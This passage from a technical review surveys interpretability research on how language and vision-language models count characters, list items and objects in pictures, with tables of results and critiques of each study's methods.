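The exponents of −0.189, −0.210 and −0.085 therefore imply that the spread in the number grows with exponents of 0.81, 0.79 and 0.92. The two human observers that Testolin and McClelland cite had exponents of 0.71 and 0.75. Llama's coefficient of variation (the relative spread) is not quite constant, since it falls by about a third between 10 and 100.

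This does not establish that the models have scalar variability, because the spread comes from the surrounding words and is only a proxy for noise. Much of that spread may not affect a comparison of two numbers, since both usually appear in the same prompt. A standard deviation estimated from five values is also typically off by about a third.

The exponent was negative at all 48 combinations of model and layer, which Cacioli argues makes the result reliable. But these are far from 48 independent tests, because each layer builds on the previous one, two of the three models are versions of the same network, and all three processed the same numbers and sentences.

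A direct test would measure how widely a model's answers scatter around each number when it cannot work out the answer exactly. This is difficult with ordinary numerals. Cacioli found that Llama and Qwen compared them correctly 99.9% of the time.

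## How language models keep a count of items in text

To say how many items a list contains, a language model has to work out the number from the items, which is closer to perceiving numerosity than reading a numeral is. The best-understood mechanism of this kind counts characters.

### Counting characters in a line

Emails, source code and court rulings often have a fixed maximum line width, so a model that continues such a text has to predict when a new line starts. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In one example, lines hold up to 50 characters and the current line has 42. A space and the word "tin" would bring it to 46, so the model writes the word. A space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model starts a new line.

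The model receives only tokens, which vary in length and don't come with character counts. It has to combine the number of characters so far, the width of the earlier lines and the length of the next word.

Attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, do most of the work of counting the characters in a line, and they do it in the first two layers. Near the start of a line, a head attends only to the last newline and adds a signal for a small number of characters. Further along, it spreads its attention over the most recent tokens and signals a larger number. For example, tokens average about four characters, so a hypothetical head that attends only to the newline for five tokens, and can then reach ten tokens more, would signal about 20 characters early in the line and about 60 late in it. The head also corrects for tokens that are longer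 or shorter than average. Other heads switch at different distances, and their sum is more precise than any one head's signal. The count is therefore already an estimate in these early layers, roughly the number of tokens times their average length.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among these averages, which lie along a twisting curve. On a straight line, 150 positions would either be too close together to tell apart or need very large activations for the high counts. A curve keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable without such large activations.

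The researchers also used a method that splits activations into recurring patterns, called features. Ten features respond to the character count, each over its own range, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. At most counts two of them are active, and their relative strength corresponds to the position on the curve.

The newline tokens represent the line width on a curve similar to the one for the character count. Some attention heads rotate one curve relative to the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, which makes these heads attend strongly to the newline when only a few characters remain. One of them gives nearly the same output for 5 remaining characters as for 17, but other heads have different offsets, and together they distinguish the number of remaining characters across the whole range.

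**Predicting the newline.** Late in the network, the model represents the number of characters remaining on the line, $i$, and the length of the next word, $j$, along nearly perpendicular directions. The word fits if $i - j \ge 0$, and a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. A boundary that Gurnee and colleagues derived from average activations distinguished real line ends from other positions with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

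Two interventions support this account. Erasing the count's subspace made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a newline. Replacing the activations within the six dimensions with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line. Some heads treat the characters "@@" as a starting point, because these mark sections in listings of code changes. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose disrupted the newline prediction, while most of the 180 character pairs tested had only a moderate effect.

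### What the character count shares with number neurons

The ten features resemble the neurons that Nieder and Miller recorded in monkeys. Each feature has a preferred range of counts, and the ranges widen as the count grows. Gurnee and colleagues note this likeness and also compare the features to place cells, neurons that respond when an animal is at a particular location.

The count is also imprecise. Probes that predicted it from the activations after the second layer had a root-mean-square error of 5 characters. If the error is proportional to the count, and all the tested line widths from 15 to 150 were equally common, the CV is about 0.09, roughly half the usual human value. But a constant error of 5 characters would give the same overall figure, so this result is not evidence of Weber's law.

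Widening ranges do not establish the law either. If the heads' errors in measuring each token's length are independent, the spread grows only with the square root of the count, as it does for a detector that misses objects at random. Other researchers have also found widening in how models represent the years of the twentieth century, so it is not specific to number perception.

The model's character count is also closer to a length than to a numerosity, because a long word adds more to it than a short one. People solve the same problem by seeing how much room is left on the page.

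In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) looked for the same representation in open models, using text wrapped at 150 characters. GPT-2 models predicted at most 20% of the newlines correctly. The best Gemma 2 model reached 78%, and Pythia-410m, which is much smaller than the largest GPT-2, reached 64%.

| Model | Layer with the best probe | $R^2$ of the probe |
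|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 11 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3 8B | 5 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.79 |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.72 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 0.49 |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.36 |

In the stronger models the averages again lay on a smooth curve, and in Llama and Gemma 2 individual features peaked at particular positions in the line. But three dimensions captured nearly all the variation, compared with six in Claude, and the count was clearest some way into the network rather than in the first two layers. The count was also less precise than in Claude. The linear probes' $R^2$ of 0.79 to 0.87 implies a typical error of 16 to 20 characters if all positions in a line are equally common, although a linear probe misses some of the information in a curve. The replication supports the curved representation, but it did not test the attention heads or intervene on the count, so it is not evidence that these models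 use the same algorithm.

### A running count in the items of a list

In *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025) studied how models count lists of one to nine fruits, mainly using Qwen2.5 7B. Their tool, CountScope, uses activation patching, which replaces an internal activation with one from another input. It copies the activations of one token, such as the fourth "apple", into a short prompt that contains a placeholder and a question about how many items there are. The model's answer shows what count was encoded in the copied activations.

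In lists of a single repeated fruit, each item encoded its position in the list. The fourth apple produced the answer "4" with a probability of 1.00, and the ninth produced "9" with a probability of 0.84. In lists of different fruits, the probability of the correct position fell to 0.57 at the fifth item and 0.12 at the ninth. The total is stored mostly in the last item's activations, and erasing them lowered the probability of the correct answer by 0.95.

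The researchers then copied the last two items of one list over the first two items of another. The model's count continued from the copied items, whereas recounting the whole list should have changed the answer little. With a source list of six and a target list of five, a continued count predicts an answer of $6 + 5 - 2 = 9$. On a scale where 0 means the intervention had no effect and 1 means it fully shifted the answer to the predicted number, the result was 0.90 when the question came before the list and 0.16 when it came after. The running count is therefore much weaker when the model reads the list before the question.

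*A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) found a similar effect in six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. Replacing the internal states of the last few items with those from another sequence carried that sequence's count forward.

This running count resembles serial counting more than estimation, because each item's count depends on the count before it. Different kinds of items also have separate counts. In a list of two apples, three oranges and four more apples, the last apple's count was four instead of six, but the count continued when only one other item interrupted the apples.

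In Qwen2.5, the numbers from 1 to 9 became readable in increasing order between about layer 5 and layer 16 of 28. Computing each count from the previous one would produce this pattern, because a token can use information from earlier tokens only after a lower layer has computed it. Hasani and colleagues conclude that a model's depth limits how far it can count.

This is plausible for the mechanism they studied, but it cannot be the only way models count. At roughly one item per layer, a 28-layer model could count to about 20. Dai and Fan found that the median model could count about 50 identical items, and the best one 627. These models may add up groups of items, or work through the sequence in writing before they answer.

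Hasani and colleagues also found that the activations for larger counts were closer together, as on a logarithmic scale. With only nine numbers, however, a counter that becomes less reliable at each step might produce the same pattern.

### Counting the commas

The separators between items also encode the count, often more reliably than the items do. For example, the third comma encodes 4, the position of the next item. When Hasani and colleagues replaced every comma's activations with those of the first comma, accuracy fell sharply, although they left the items unchanged.

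Changing the separators in the text had a similar effect. This table shows accuracy on lists of one repeated fruit, with the question after the list:

| Separators | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commas | 92% | 94% |
| Some commas deleted | 56% | 8% |
| Some commas repeated | 8% | 56% |
| Some commas replaced by other marks | 8% | 17% |
| No separators | 97% | 19% |

Qwen2.5 can count the fruit when the text has no commas, but irregular commas cause it to miscount. Punctuation would not change a person's impression of how many apples there are. CountScope also finds counts in the activations that vision-language models compute from pictures, but these counts are less regular.

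### Correct counts that do not reach the answer

Several studies from 2026 conclude that models often hold the correct count but still give a wrong answer. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked five small models how many times the word "apple" appeared in a list that repeated it ten times. Two Qwen2.5 models answered correctly. Llama 3.2 1B and the smallest Qwen2.5 model answered 8, and Llama 3.2 3B answered 14.

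In all five models, a linear probe could predict the count from the activations at the end of the prompt. Venkatesh located the point where the wrong number took over with the logit lens, which converts intermediate activations into output probabilities. In the three models that failed, an MLP block at 85% to 93% of the network's depth caused the error. An MLP block is the part of a layer that processes each token's activations separately. The block in Llama 1B shifted the most probable number from 12 to 8 for every list of 8 to 15 items that Venkatesh tested, so its effect did not depend on the actual length.

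Removing the block did not repair Llama 1B, which never gave the correct answer for ten apples. In Llama 3B, replacing the block's output with its average on other prompts had a clearer effect:

| Apples in the list | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer after the replacement | 8 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

All six answers are within one of the correct number, so the model had a fairly good count even when it gave the fixed answer of 14. Separating the apples with commas, line breaks or vertical bars also restored the correct answer in this model.

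The probe is weaker evidence than the interventions. In a row of identical words, the number of words also determines the length of the prompt, so a probe could predict the count perfectly from the last token's position, even if the model had never counted anything. Venkatesh also trained each probe on only 13 such prompts.

Letter counting largely avoids this problem, because the prompt's length is a poor guide to how often a letter occurs. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models questions such as how many times "p" occurs in "apple". The correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and the models did about as well as guessing. Qwen and Gemma almost always answered 1, while Llama gave each of the three answers equally often.

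Probes recovered the letter count from the word's last token more than 80% of the time in most layers. They did worse at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, so some of the information is lost. Datta and colleagues also found that the last layers shifted probability from the correct answer to the wrong one. In Qwen2.5 3B, the final layer's attention heads accounted for about 9 percentage points of this shift and its MLP block for another 8. But they measured this only on questions the models got wrong, where a wrong answer must end up more probable than the correct one, so the results probably exaggerate how much harm the last layers do in general.

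### A direction that the output does not read

Another explanation is that counting errors arise in the last step, when the model compares its final activations with a stored vector for each possible token. Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, had models count animals of one kind in short passages. The passages varied in length and in how many other animals they mentioned, so length did not indicate the count. In Qwen3 8B, a probe recovered the count with an $R^2$ above 0.99, yet the model gave the correct number only 7% of the time.

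Garcia found that the direction encoding the count was almost perpendicular to the stored vectors for the digits, with cosines of at most 0.032. In *The Unembedding Bottleneck*, Sunnam, Magazine and colleagues report the same geometry for counts up to nine. They raised accuracy by up to 80% in six models by making a small correction to the stored vectors.

The angle explains less than it seems to. Qwen3 8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016. Near-perpendicular directions are therefore what one would expect if training had never linked the two. Garcia's own repairs also suggest that the main problem lies earlier:

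| Change to Qwen3 8B | Accuracy when choosing among nine digits | Accuracy in free text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 7% |
| Retraining the vectors of the nine digits | 61% | 0% |
| Adjusting the attention weights | 96% | 83% |

Garcia's probe averaged the activations of all the mentions of the animal, so the relevant tokens were already selected. The model answers from the last token of the prompt, so it has to gather the information from those tokens itself. Adjusting the attention weights may work because it improves this step.

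### Different models, different mistakes

Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, gave seven models the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items. The models failed in different ways, which would not be expected if the difficulty lay in the input, for instance because tokens split up the items or attention spread too thinly.

| Model | Accuracy on lists of common words | Even minus odd lengths, 10 to 15 items | Wrong answers that were too low |
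|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 86% | +10 points | 11% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 70% | +40 points | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 58% | +36 points | 75% |
| R1-Distill Qwen 32B | 45% | +39 points | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | −24 points | 99% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 38% | +24 points | 94% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 30% | +5 points | 95% |

Qwen2.5 32B correctly counted every list of ten common words but only 5% of lists of eleven, for which it tended to output 12. OLMo's wrong answers clustered on a few mid-range numbers, and Llama undercounted. Every model counted random strings more accurately than common words, even though random strings took about four times as many tokens per item. The number of tokens is therefore not what makes counting hard, although random strings are also easier to tell apart.

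When a model was wrong, a probe still recovered the true list length 85% to 96% of the time. Most of the common words are probably single tokens, so the probe may partly be measuring prompt length. After training on lists of 3 to 10 items, it predicted about 10 for every list of 11 to 15. If the count were encoded along one straight direction, the predictions would have kept rising, so the count may lie on a curve here too, as it does for characters.

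Ait Hou and colleagues reversed and halved the output of a late MLP block, which fixed 20% to 25% of the counting failures on odd lengths in two Qwen models but only 5.5% in Gemma 2 27B. Both families tend to give even numbers, but evidently for different reasons. Even in Qwen2.5 32B, the change fixed 84 answers but broke 182. One model from each of the Qwen, Gemma and OLMo families counted almost perfectly when it first listed the items one by one.

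### Estimates or slips

Most of these errors look like systematic slips. The strongest evidence comes from Dai and Fan, who report how 205 models counted long rows of identical items. Apart from isolated mistakes, a typical model was exact up to some length and almost always wrong beyond it. Claude Sonnet 5 reached 89 items and Claude Fable 5 reached 317. An estimator with a coefficient of variation of 0.15 would give the exact number about 3% of the time for 89 items and less than 1% of the time for 317, and its accuracy would fall gradually, not suddenly.

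Beyond the limit, many answers differed from the truth by a constant, often exactly 100. Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 too low in 32 of its 47 errors, and the last digit of its answers stayed correct. An estimator that was off by 100 would be unlikely to get the last digit right. The same pattern appeared when the model wrote its answer in words, so the error does not come from writing out the digits, though it may occur in the reasoning the model writes first. A person who counts aloud and loses track of the hundreds would make the same mistake.

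Other wrong answers were the same round numbers whatever the true count was. The separator also mattered. One leading model counted 89 letters separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs. These results do not fit a noisy sense of quantity.

Early layers of a language model may contain a rough estimate of a count that the model's answers do not reflect. In the six open models Dai and Fan studied, a probe on an early layer still gave higher readings for longer sequences beyond the point where the answers failed. In five of the six, the readings rose 0.3 to 0.5 times as fast as they had before that point. At the last layer, the readings fell as the true count rose.

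## How vision-language models compute a count and why the answer can miss it

A VLM's vision encoder divides a picture into patches and turns them into image tokens, and each token can use information from all the others. The language model then processes the image tokens followed by the question, but here each token can use information only from earlier ones. The answer comes from the last token of the prompt, so information about number has to move from tokens spread across the picture to that single token and then be converted into a numeral. The model can fail to keep the objects apart, fail to combine them into a total, or compute a usable total and still give the wrong answer.

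### From the picture to the last token

Che and colleagues traced this path in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose language part has 28 layers. They made 100 pairs of dot pictures with the same layout but different numbers of dots, such as three and five. They ran the model on one picture, replaced the activations of some tokens at one layer with those from the other picture, and recorded how often the answer switched to the other picture's number.

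Replacing the image tokens had a strong effect up to about layer 15. After that, their effect dropped sharply, while the effect of replacing the last token of the prompt rose and peaked at layer 23. Replacing the question had almost no effect at any layer. InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL showed the same shift from the image tokens to the last token. In LLaVA-1.5, the weakest of the tested models at naming the number of dots, the count did not transfer to the last token.

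Attention heads carry out this transfer. Of the model's 784 heads, 43 had a noticeable effect on the answer. The researchers examined them with a tool called HeadLens, which converts the output of a single head into the words it makes more probable. They distinguish four kinds of head:

| Kind of head | Main layers | Where it attends | Words its output favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual grounding | 1 | Objects in the picture | Colours and shapes |
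| Routing from image to text | 18–24 | Mostly the picture | Numbers |
| Aggregation | Late, such as 26 | Mostly the text of the prompt | The final answer |
| Awareness of existence or difficulty | 23 and 26 | Varies | "1", or words about difficulty |

One aggregation head in layer 26 puts only 3% of its attention on the picture, yet the word it promotes most strongly is the correct number 55% of the time. It probably collects what the routing heads have passed to the last token. But the categories overlap, since another aggregation head in the same layer puts 31% of its attention on the picture.

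The awareness category is based on two heads. One favours "1" whenever the picture contains an object. The other favours "unnecessary" when there is one dot, and a mix of digits and the Chinese words for "difficult" and "impossible" when there are many. Because more dots are harder to count, this second head may respond to large numbers rather than difficulty. Testing it on pictures of a few blurred or overlapping objects could show which.

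To count objects, a model must first distinguish them. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found that Qwen2-VL-7B uses location to do this when it describes a scene. Heads in layers 18 to 21 work out the position of the next object to describe, and heads in layers 21 to 27 use that position to retrieve its colour and shape. When the researchers swapped the position codes of two objects, the model reported the other object's colour, with an effectiveness of 93% to 99%. The position heads attend to the objects already described, which may be how the model avoids describing one twice.

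Counting also requires keeping track of separate objects, although Assouel and colleagues did not test counting. If models use the same position codes to count, they could miscount even identical black dots by confusing their positions.

### Counts in the background

CountScope, the tool that Hasani and colleagues used to read the count encoded in lists of fruit, also works on pictures. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the researchers copied either the tokens that covered objects or those that covered the empty background. The table gives the average probability of the correct number:

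| Size of picture | Object tokens | Background tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 patches | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| 6 × 6 patches | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| 10 × 10 patches | 0.42 | 0.61 |

A background patch contains no objects, so its information about number must come from elsewhere in the picture. The vision encoder makes this possible by letting every patch draw on all the others. Commas in a list play a similar role to background patches.

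The count also builds up from object to object in pictures, but less cleanly than in text. When the researchers copied only one object and the patches around it, the third object produced the answer "3" with a probability of 0.71, but the fourth produced "4" with a probability of only 0.34 and "5" with 0.49. The signal weakened beyond five objects, roughly where many VLMs begin to give the wrong number.

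Hasani's group then swapped the last object's activations between two pictures. When the copied object came from a picture with more objects, the model answered with that picture's count. When it came from a picture with fewer, the answer was usually one less than the number actually shown. For example, replacing the last of seven objects with the last of three should give six, because the sixth object still encodes "6". The model seems to answer with the largest count encoded anywhere in the picture, not simply the last object's count. If so, a single region with too high a count could be enough to make it overcount.

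### Reading the number layer by layer

Fu and colleagues looked for where strong and weak VLMs diverge. At each layer, they averaged the activations of the image tokens and trained a linear probe to identify which of twelve numbers of dots the picture contained. The probes could identify the number early in the vision encoder, and by the end of the encoder they could do so in strong and weak models alike. The models diverged in the language part, where the number stayed readable through the later layers of the stronger models but became harder to read towards the output in the weaker ones.

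However, the averaging may do part of the counting. Suppose a picture has 1,000 tokens, each dot fills one token, and a feature is 1 for tokens with a dot and 0 for the rest. The average of that feature is 0.01 for 10 dots and 0.1 for 100. A probe can therefore recover the number from the average even if each token encodes only whether it contains a dot. The dots were also all the same size, so total area increased with number.

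Che's group used a probe that avoids this problem by averaging only the tokens that cover objects. Seven tokens that each mean "dot" have the same average as three, so the probe can recover the total only if the tokens themselves carry information about it. Its accuracy was low in the early layers and rose steeply between layers 15 and 23. The total therefore seems to form much later than the probes by Fu's group suggest. By then the answer already depends less and less on the image tokens, so the model may not use all the information the probe finds there.

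Fu's group also examined how the language part of each VLM encodes the written numbers from 1 to 100. In the four stronger models, the numbers lay in nearly the right order along the main direction of variation, and a logarithmic scale fitted their positions better than a linear one (an average $R^2$ of 0.95 against 0.73). The three weaker models had less orderly scales. But the smallest InternVL3 model had the lowest accuracy even though a logarithmic scale fitted its numbers fairly well ($R^2$ = 0.84). Encoding written numbers on a logarithmic scale is evidently not enough for a model to name the number of objects in a picture.

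Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2025), in *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting*, instead probed VLMs layer by layer on pictures of up to nine simple shapes and traced the errors to the final layer, the output layer, which converts activations into words. Retraining only that layer improved accuracy by up to 21%. Che's group objects that on such simple pictures a linear probe can exceed 99% before the VLM has processed anything. The gain from retraining is stronger evidence than the probing, because the output layer can only use what the rest of the network has computed.

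### Training on 49 stones and testing on 50

Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed case for a correct internal count in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*. They built a tiny VLM, with two layers in the vision encoder and two in the language part, so that they could control everything in its training. Its task was to say how many black stones were in a picture of a 19-by-19 Go board. The boards also had white stones, so the total area covered by stones did not indicate the answer.

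The researchers first taught the language part to count a given letter in strings of 361 characters, with up to 99 occurrences. They then trained the whole model on boards with 0 to 49 black stones, while continuing the text training. The model therefore practiced giving answers from 50 to 99 only on text.

The model counted letters perfectly up to 99 and stones perfectly up to 49. Its accuracy was 0% with 50 or more stones and also collapsed with 100 or more letters, so it had not learned a general counting rule in either format.

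To test whether the model had lost information about the stones, Pang and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict whether each image token contained a black stone. They called the number of positive predictions the "hidden number". They trained the probe only on boards with up to 49 stones, but the hidden number was correct up to 120.

The model could also compare quantities it could not name. The researchers trained it to say whether a board and a string contained the same number of black stones and target letters, again with at most 49 stones. On boards with 50 to 99 stones it was right more than 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy began to fall in the middle of that range and reached chance from 100 upward. (The paper's introduction mentions matching 110 stones to 110 letters as an example of what the model can do, which its results do not support.)

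Pang's group concludes that the model detects the stones and represents their quantity, and fails only when converting that quantity into a numeral. Their fractured magnitude hypothesis is that VLMs learn one scale for quantities in pictures and another for quantities in text, with no general link between them. A model could then name a visual quantity only if its training paired that quantity with its numeral.

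### Whether the model has the total

The number recovered with the probe is weak evidence that the model computes a total. Each stone fills one patch, so the probe only has to classify each patch as a black stone, a white stone or an empty point, and the researchers' program adds up the results. The same procedure would work on a photograph of the board, one square at a time. The probe result shows that the stones remain separable inside the network, which counting requires, but not that the network has combined them.

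Pang's group also probed the language part, and the probes were 100% accurate in both of its layers. The group infers that the last layer encodes the exact number. But these probes use the same method as the earlier ones, so they show only that each token still indicates whether it contains a stone.

In a more informative experiment, the researchers hid stones by blocking attention to tokens that the probe had identified as stones. Hiding one to four stones lowered the model's answer by exactly that number almost every time, and hiding five did so in about three quarters of cases. So the model combines the stones, and each contributes one to the answer. But all these boards had at most 49 stones, a range in which the model was always right. A natural next step would be to hide three stones on a board of 52. If the model then answered 49, it would be processing larger boards normally and failing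 only when the total was too large.

The comparison task is the strongest reply, because nobody adds anything up for the model and the boards have more stones than any in its training. But a model can check whether two sets are equal without knowing the size of either, just as a person can see that there are as many cups as saucers by pairing them. A network could do something similar by adding a small amount for every stone and subtracting the same amount for every letter. Equal sets would give zero whether there were 30 of each or 75, so the result would stay within the trained range even when the totals did not. The experiment therefore shows that some of the model's processing of quantity extends beyond 49, but not that the model represents 75 and cannot express it.

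### How separate the two number scales are

The comparison result is also hard to reconcile with the fractured magnitude hypothesis. If the model can match 75 stones to 75 letters, it has some common measure for pictures and text but lacks a link from a large number of stones to a numeral, which is a narrower fault than having two unconnected scales.

Pang's group supports the hypothesis with the pattern of wrong answers. On boards with 50 or more stones, the model often answered 49, 5 or 6, or nothing at all, rather than numbers scattered around the true count. The researchers interpret these as memorised answers that the model falls back on. The 5s and 6s may have another explanation, because the model writes numbers one digit at a time. On its training boards, a 5 or 6 was always the last digit, as in 5 or 25. If the answer 5 came mainly from boards with 50 to 59 stones, the model found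 the right first digit and then stopped. Training only on boards with up to 44 stones would help test this, because the numbers from 45 to 49 need no new first digit.

The second piece of evidence comes from removing attention heads one by one to find the smallest set that each task needed. The sets for stones and letters did not overlap in 73.58% of cases. But the language part has only four heads, two in each layer, so if each task needed one head chosen at random, the two heads would differ 75% of the time. Whether 73.58% is higher than chance therefore depends on how many heads each task needs.

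Even clearly separate circuits would not prove that the scales are unrelated. Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, gave Google's Gemma 4 12B the same sums as text and as pictures of text. For each format, they found a small set of directions in the activations that determined the answer. When the operation was the same, the directions from one format recovered only 53.2% of their effect in the other, but a single rotation and rescaling raised this to 91.4%. This suggests that the model places numbers from text and pictures along different directions but arranges them in the same way. The pictures showed written numerals, not sets of objects, so the experiment does not refute the hypothesis by Pang's group.

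### The same test on a large model

Pang's group repeated its tests on Qwen3-VL-32B, using 6-by-6 boards with up to 20 black stones. The model counted letters correctly more than half the time throughout, but its accuracy on stones fell sharply above five and approached zero by 15. The count that the probe read from the model's internal activations was off by less than 0.1 stones on average. The probes stayed more than 99% accurate through the first 40 layers of the language part and became slightly less accurate in the last 20.

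Here too, the stones are separable but the answers are wrong, though the errors look different. Qwen3-VL's stone counts were widely spread and drifted away from the correct number. Pang's group had said of the tiny model that an uncertain model would scatter its answers around the correct number, while a model with a broken link would keep giving a few fixed answers. By that standard, Qwen3-VL is closer to an uncertain model.

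The wide scatter also makes Qwen3-VL look more like a person estimating, but the researchers report no coefficient of variation, so it is unclear whether the spread grows in proportion to the number. The prompt also told the model to write a short check before answering, such as the count for each row, and some of the errors may have come from that check.

### A count at the last token

Probes on the last token of the prompt avoid the main objection to the hidden number, because the model itself has to gather the information at that token. El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, trained such probes on four VLMs with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using pictures of one to nine objects. They trained one set of probes to predict the true number and another to predict the model's answer.

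Most types of probe recovered the true number with F1 scores above 0.8, and their scores were nearly perfect in Qwen3-VL-8B. The smallest model, InternVL2-1B, named the right number in only 24% to 30% of the same kinds of picture. The true number became readable in earlier layers than the model's answer did. A probe that had to read the number as a position along a single straight line did poorly in the later layers, possibly because the count lies on a curve, as the character count in Claude does. Because all objects were the same size, the probes may have partly read total area, but the last token still contained enough information for a better answer.

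El-Shangiti's group then scored how closely the directions used by the two sets of probes matched, from 0 for perpendicular to 1 for identical. The score was close to 0 for the nonlinear probes and higher, though still limited, for the linear ones. They conclude that the model encodes the correct count along directions that its answer barely uses. But near-perpendicular directions are weak evidence for this, as they were in Garcia's study of text, because two nonlinear probes with different starting weights might use different directions even if they learned the same labels. Comparing two such probes, both trained on the true number, would show how much of the mismatch comes from the probes.

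A direction that the output layer does not read may also have a normal function. In Gemma, Juan's group found 13 such directions among the 22 that determined an answer. Changing the number encoded in these 13 did not change the first digit but changed the second in 77.6% of cases, so the model seems to use them to store the rest of the number for later output.

To test whether the probe's directions affect the answer, El-Shangiti's group changed the activations of InternVL2-1B as it answered. They pushed the last token's activation away from the probe's direction for the model's answer and towards its direction for the true number. On pictures with varied colours and shapes, accuracy rose from about 27% to 46%, while random pushes of the same size had no effect or lowered it. This shows that the directions influence the answer, but it is weaker evidence that the model had already computed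 the right count. The researchers used the true number to choose the direction, and a push towards "seven" could make "seven" more likely even if the model had never computed it.

Their practical method does not need the true number after training. A probe predicts whether the model's answer is wrong, and if it predicts an error, a second prompt tells the model the answer is wrong and asks again. This improved accuracy by 5.3 percentage points on average and by up to 15.6, from 34.6% to 50.2% in InternVL2-4B. Asking again every time reached 50.9% on the same pictures, so in that case most of the gain came from the second attempt. In InternVL2-1B, asking again every time lowered accuracy from 26.5% to 23.5%, while asking only when the probe predicted an error raised it to 31.8%.

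### Comparing without naming

People can also compare quantities they cannot name. For example, someone can see which of two crowds is larger without being able to say that one has 75 people. People use the approximate number system to make the comparison, but naming a quantity requires a learned link from that system to words. Similarly, the tiny VLM can compare quantities on boards where it completely fails to name them.

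However, the likeness is limited because human comparison depends on the ratio between the numbers, whereas the tiny model's accuracy depended on how far the numbers were from its training range. Its accuracy fell to chance above 99, where both the boards and the strings were larger than any it had trained on.

The task also differs from the usual test of the approximate number system, in which participants judge which of two sets is larger. Pang's group asked whether the two sets were equal, and an approximate sense is poor at judging exact equality. Someone with a Weber fraction of 0.15 would often judge 75 and 80 to be the same. An accuracy of 70% could come from such a rough sense if the unequal pairs were far apart, or from something much more precise if they differed by only a few items. Varying the ratio between the unequal sets while keeping their size constant would distinguish these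 possibilities.

The tiny model and people also make different errors when they name a number. People who see 75 dots too briefly to count them give answers such as 60 or 80, because they have learned to use number words for a whole scale of quantities. The tiny model's answers of 49 and 5 suggest that it learned a separate label for each number in its training, while Qwen3-VL's scattered answers are closer to what a person would say.

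## Counting one object at a time

When people count a set instead of estimating it, their answer is exactly right unless they skip an item or count one twice.

Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, describe step-by-step counting in language models with a simple formula. If each step fails independently with probability $\gamma$, the chance of a correct total for $N$ items is

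$$(1-\gamma)^N$$

With a $\gamma$ of 0.02, a model would be right 90% of the time for 5 items, 67% for 20 and 13% for 100. If every failure skips one item, the model behaves like a detector that misses objects at random, so its answers for 100 items are usually wrong but close to the correct number.

### Reasoning about pictures

Budny, Ghods and colleagues (2025), in *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning*, propose that VLMs fail where people have to work through a picture item by item. They showed people and four VLMs pictures of one to eight irregular shapes. The shapes were either separate or heavily overlapping, and either all had the same colour or each had its own. The researchers also tested three reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI's o3 with tools for cropping and rotating pictures. This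 table shows accuracy with eight shapes:

| | Separate, one colour | Separate, own colours | Overlapping, one colour | Overlapping, own colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.9% | 93.8% | 73.5% | 73.9% |
| VLMs, answer only | 58.5% | 75.0% | 9.5% | 14.5% |
| VLMs, step by step | 70.9% | 78.4% | 6.0% | 18.1% |
| Reasoning models | 79.2% | 99.3% | 8.7% | 29.3% |
| o3 with picture tools | 100% | 100% | 10.0% | 28.0% |

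Reasoning in words works best when each shape has its own colour, because distinct objects are easier to track in a written list. Cropping helps when a crop can isolate a shape. Neither method helps much when shapes overlap.

The reasoning models differed from the four VLMs, so reasoning may not account for all of their advantage. Budny and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.97 between people's response times and the models' accuracy. The p-value implies only about eight data points, probably the eight set sizes. Any task that gets harder as the number grows would produce a similar correlation, so the gains from reasoning and cropping are better evidence for their hypothesis.

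### Labels and boxes

Hou, Mi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Visual Enumeration Abilities of Specialized Counting Architectures and Vision-Language Models*, tried three prompts. One asked only for the number, the second also asked for a label for each object, and the third asked for a box around each object as well. They tested four VLMs and three specialised counters, which are programs built only to count objects. One set of pictures showed 8 to 40 computer-generated solids with almost no overlap, and another consisted of photographs with up to 40 objects. The table gives each VLM's results with its best prompt:

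| Model | Exact, solids | Average error, solids | Exact, photographs | Average error, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 0.41 | 51% | 2.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61% | 0.64 | 21% | 3.39 |
| Qwen3-VL | 30% | 1.67 | 23% | 3.66 |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 2.07 | 20% | 3.46 |
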